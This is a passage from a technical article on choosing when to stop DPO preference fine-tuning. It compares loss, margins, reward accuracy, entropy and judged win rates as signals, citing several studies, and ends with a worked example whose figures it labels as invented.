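The loss is good for spotting runs that have plainly failed. A training loss that stays near 0.693 means that the margins have hardly moved, and a rising held-out loss is a sign of overfitting. But the loss is a poor measure of how fast the model is still changing, because it flattens as the margin grows, as *LSC-DPO* (2026) also describes. With β = 0.1, widening a pair's margin from 0 to 20 lowers its loss by 0.57, but widening it from 30 to 50 lowers the loss by only 0.04. The loss can therefore plateau while the margins are still growing as fast as before. As the previous section explained, losses at different β are not comparable.

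Barla and colleagues found that, even within one run, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is not reliably the best. In the Pythia run described at the start, the loss reached its minimum after the best checkpoint. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports supervised runs in which the held-out loss was lowest near step 600, but two of the models did best on their tasks at step 1,396, the end of training. No fixed correction, such as stopping a little before the minimum, would suit both cases.

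Reward accuracy has one advantage over the loss: it does not change when the margins are multiplied by β. But it counts a pair the same whether the margin is 1 or 100, so once most margins are positive, it can barely reflect further training.

The average margin increases with overtraining, but it doesn't show where the growth came from. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium was trained for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data.

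| Epoch | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The margin between the chosen and rejected answers grew by 117, even though both became less likely. The drop in the rejected answers' likelihood added 178 to the margin, and the drop in the chosen answers' likelihood subtracted 61. A developer who plotted only the margin would see steady progress and miss the drop in the chosen answers' likelihood.

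The chosen answer's log-probability is therefore worth plotting separately, and in one recent study it was the most useful of the logged figures. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service requests. Each of the 161 preference pairs contrasted an action from a successful attempt at a task with one from a failed attempt. Tang tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps, and gives details for three. In the table, a positive chosen reward means that the chosen actions have become more likely than under the reference model.

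| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | better in three of four domains |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | banking score collapsed |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

The first two runs differ only in length. Fifty more steps widened the margin by more than a third, left reward accuracy almost unchanged and reduced the banking score to 0.01. The third run had the widest margin and the highest accuracy, but it lost abilities that the model had before. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to a healthy checkpoint than the margin or reward accuracy.

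That rule probably doesn't carry over to ordinary chat, partly because Tang trained and tested on the same set of tasks. Chat also differs from a task such as cancelling a customer's booking, where few actions are correct and any probability lost by the correct one is likely to go to a mistake. In open-ended chat, as explained earlier, it may go to other good answers. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) found that the chosen answers consistently lost probability during DPO on two instruction-following datasets. It links this loss to a broadening of the model's distribution, which it describes as key to following instructions well. A fall in the chosen answers' log-probability is therefore a weak reason to stop training a chat model, though it is a reason to read the model's current outputs.

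### How well the signals pick the best settings

The most thorough test of these signals is the Qwen3 experiment by Mahadik and colleagues. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, then one epoch of DPO (about 2,030 steps) on roughly 259,000 pairs from Dolci, an open dataset. They tested every size with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and added more settings where the results looked promising, for a total of 10 to 18 per size.

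They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges written answers. The other seven are static benchmarks, which test abilities such as science, mathematics and common sense without a judge.

At 4 billion parameters, the models trained with the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With that gap, the best model would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the model before it by 176 points, so the worst setting must have ended roughly 120 points below where it started.

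Validation loss would not have prevented such a choice. On the regret scale, which runs from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. Picking a setting at random would average 0.50 if scores were spread evenly between best and worst. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst of all for chat.

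In a separate, preliminary search, the researchers used validation loss to guide the choice of settings, running 20 trials at each model size. The trial with the lowest loss had a mean regret of 0.39 on chat and 0.16 on static benchmarks, so the loss may predict static abilities better than conversational ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, that trial ranked 16th of 18 on chat.

The table shows how well three signals' rankings of the settings matched the final ranking on all eleven benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. For validation loss and reward accuracy, the researchers compared only settings with the same β.

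| Model size | Low validation loss | Reward accuracy | Benchmark scores after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Each β had only a few learning rates, so the first two columns are rough. Relying on reward accuracy is still risky for anyone who tunes on small models to save money, because it ranked the settings almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes but was useless or misleading at the larger ones.

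Benchmark scores are a better guide, but the result depends on which benchmarks are used. The chat benchmarks mostly agreed with one another about which settings were best, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. The static benchmarks hardly agreed with one another (−0.10 to 0.27), which is partly to be expected because they test different abilities. At 4 billion parameters, the static average was best at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the chat average was best at 4 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate tested. A run at the higher rate could therefore count as overtrained on the chat benchmarks despite doing well on the static ones.

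A single chat benchmark or judge can also be misleading. Two judge models ranked the settings in nearly the same order for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but disagreed at 0.6 billion (−0.27), perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 ranked the settings in roughly the opposite order to the other three chat benchmarks, whose rankings were very similar.

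### Borrowed settings and short trial runs

Developers often reuse settings that worked for another model, but the same experiment suggests that this is risky. The best core setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a regret of 0.997 on the 4-billion model, almost the worst available. The best setting for the 0.6-billion model did much better on the 8-billion model, with a regret of 0.29, so closeness in size did not predict how well a setting would transfer. The best settings also differed between Qwen and Llama models of similar size, except at the smallest size.

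Mahadik and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed the data, repeating the core grid on UltraFeedback. For the two largest models, the best setting on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. The researchers attribute this to the preference data, but the UltraFeedback runs were also much shorter, at 469 steps. At every size, the best overall setting on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate in the grid. This would be expected if a higher rate was making up for fewer steps, so the content of the pairs may explain only part of the reversal.

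Short trial runs of the target model were more useful. Benchmark scores after 600 steps, about 30% of training, gave much the same ranking as the final scores (last column of the table). At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at that point also finished best. On UltraFeedback, the chat rankings at 30% of training had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final rankings.

However, no single cut-off worked everywhere. The correlation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback was only 0.08 at step 96, about 20% of training, and recovered to 0.72 by step 144. The setting that finished best for Llama 3.2 1B did not take the lead until step 1,400. Early scores are better for discarding weak settings, as the researchers recommend, than for picking the best one.

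The experiment used one training run per setting, so some differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. It also compared only finished runs, so it supports using benchmark scores to choose a learning rate and β, but it did not test when to stop a run.

### Two warning signs in the model's next-token choices

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for signs that training should stop. They trained two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss adapted from SLiC. They trained for at most one epoch on UltraFeedback (62,600 pairs) and a private collection of over 100,000 pairs that covers several languages, code and safety. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

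Widening the probability gap between chosen and rejected answers did not improve the writing. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback where this gap had become very large, the win probability declined after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch. The best models gave both chosen and rejected answers probabilities in the middle of the range across models. Models that gave chosen answers a higher probability recalled facts better on two sets of trivia-style questions, so tuning only for chat may sacrifice some factual recall.

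Both warning signs concern the ten tokens that the model considers most likely at each step of writing. The first sign is falling entropy among them. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. It is highest when all ten are equally likely and zero when one of them has all the probability. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first and then began to fall, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability.

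Shi and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to tokens in the chosen answers losing some of their probability, which makes reasonable alternatives more likely. They argue that when entropy falls again, those tokens have become too unlikely and others have become more likely than them. The squeezing effect described earlier, which moves probability to whatever is already most likely, would also lower entropy. The number of distinct phrases kept rising throughout, so counting them did not reveal the overtraining.

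The second sign is a decline in the total probability of the ten tokens. The model is then spreading probability over the rest of its vocabulary, so its output becomes more random and may switch to another language mid-answer. This sign appeared in the hinge-loss runs, where quality declined even though entropy never started to fall. It did not appear in repeat analyses with IPO on UltraFeedback or with the 7-billion-parameter model on the private data. For DPO itself, entropy is the better-supported sign.

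Neither sign is ready to use as an automatic stopping rule. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold, but they don't give a value for the threshold or test the rule. In some of their runs on the private data, entropy fell and then recovered along with win probability, so a rule that stopped at the first fall might have ended those runs too soon. The result is also hard to repeat because the prompts and the judge are private too.

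No later study seems to have tested these signs directly in DPO. The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on freshly generated answers. *DCPO* (2025) reports that entropy collapsed under GRPO, a common method of this kind, and that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became markedly worse after about 170 steps. Under another method, entropy stayed high and unstable, and training was also worse. These two extremes resemble the two signs. But low entropy does harm in reinforcement learning partly because it gives the model less varied answers to learn from, and ordinary DPO doesn't learn from the model's own answers.

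### Distance, length and judged answers

KL divergence can distinguish runs with identical losses, as the previous section showed, but it doesn't measure whether moving away from the reference model improved the output. The KL at which Rafailov and colleagues found that quality peaks varies with the model and the data, so no single value is safe for every run.

A tiny divergence does not rule out damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the logged divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007. The training reward went up, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. GRPO differs from DPO, but with either method, a change that is small on average can alter a few decisive words.

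Answer length is easy to record once the model has written some answers. It mainly serves as a check on the judge, since many judges favour long answers. By the end of the legal experiment, answers had grown by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon, while accuracy had collapsed. Length can't be reliably inferred from log-probabilities. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the chosen answers' log-probability and the length of what the models wrote (−0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger).

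That leaves judged answers, which come closest to what developers care about and which they can collect during training. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated about ten checkpoints per run using eleven benchmarks and two judges, which took 29% of their total computing time. Using a few hundred prompts and one judge would take far less.

Picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints tends to overstate how good it is, because its score is partly luck. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes this problem for early stopping in general. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the top one would look about 3.4 points better than it was, on average. Using the same prompts for all of them reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the final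 estimate should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

It also helps to count how many individual answers improved or got worse, as well as comparing averages. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to produce formal, checkable reasoning, does this for a 4-billion-parameter model before and after DPO. Both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 were solved only by the DPO version and 8 only by the earlier one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the counts were 13 and 8, which could easily be chance. In the legal experiment, 141 of 320 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

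### A procedure applied to an invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a chat model on harmlessness pairs for 1,000 steps with β = 0.1 and saves a checkpoint every 200 steps. Before starting, it sets aside 500 harmlessness pairs, 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 prompts. The helpfulness pairs are the opposing pairs, which the team needs because the loss on harmlessness pairs wouldn't show a reversed preference for helpfulness. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* demonstrated that DPO can reverse one preference while fitting others.

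The team measures every checkpoint against the same reference model, the one from before DPO. Some training schemes replace the reference during training. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, uses the checkpoint selected at each stage as the reference for the next, and selects checkpoints by the share of pairs that have improved relative to the current reference. That works for judging one stage, but over a whole run it would hide earlier damage, because a pair whose gap had shrunk by 10 before the reference was replaced and grown by 1 since would count as improved.

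At each checkpoint, the team computes the average margin and reward accuracy on the held-out harmlessness pairs. On the helpfulness pairs, it uses the four-group count described earlier to track how many the model ranks correctly, and how many have switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong since training began. The model then answers the 500 prompts, and a judge compares its answers with those of the starting model.

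| Step | Average margin | Reward accuracy | Helpfulness pairs ranked correctly | Rankings gained / lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 62.0% | – | 50% |
| 200 | 4 | 64% | 62.4% | 14 / 12 | 56% |
| 400 | 8 | 68% | 61.6% | 22 / 24 | 59% |
| 600 | 13 | 70% | 59.0% | 27 / 42 | 57% |
| 800 | 18 | 71% | 55.4% | 30 / 63 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 72% | 52.0% | 32 / 82 | 47% |

If the team chose a checkpoint by margin and reward accuracy, it would keep the last one. By then the model has lost 50 more helpfulness rankings than it has gained, and its answers are probably no better than before training.

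To find where the decline begins, the team needs to know which changes are larger than chance would explain. A rough test is whether the difference between gains and losses exceeds twice the square root of their sum. At step 400 the difference is 2 and the threshold is 14, so the change is well within chance. At step 600 the difference is 15 and the threshold is 17, which is suggestive but not conclusive. At step 800 the difference is 33 and the threshold is 19, so the decline is larger than chance would explain.

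To find which pairs are responsible, the team sorts the helpfulness pairs once into quartiles, by the reference model's gap between chosen and rejected answers, and keeps the same groups throughout. Between steps 400 and 600, the average margin falls by 1, 4, 3 and 8, from the lowest quartile to the highest. The highest quartile's margin falls most, but its gaps were so wide that few of its rankings change. Most of the newly lost rankings are in the second quartile, where many gaps were close to zero. If those pairs turn out to contrast a useful answer with an unnecessary refusal, the team knows what kind of pair to add to the next run.

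Sorting the harmlessness pairs the same way gives margin changes of +1, +2, +5 and +12. The extra 200 steps mostly increased the margins on pairs that the model had ranked correctly before training.

The win rates of the remaining candidates, steps 200, 400 and 600, are too close to separate on 500 prompts, so the team compares them directly on 1,000 new prompts. Step 400 beats step 200 in 55% of comparisons and step 600 in 54%, each more than two standard errors above 50%. Step 400's win rate against the starting model on the new prompts is 57%, slightly below the 59% that helped it get selected. The team reads a sample of its answers, checks their length and a few static benchmarks, finds nothing wrong and keeps it.

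The team keeps the checkpoint saved at step 400 rather than starting a new run planned for 400 steps. Learning rates usually decline towards the end of a run, so the new run would make smaller updates in its second half and finish closer to the reference model. The resulting model might be better or worse than the checkpoint, and the team would have to score it to find out.
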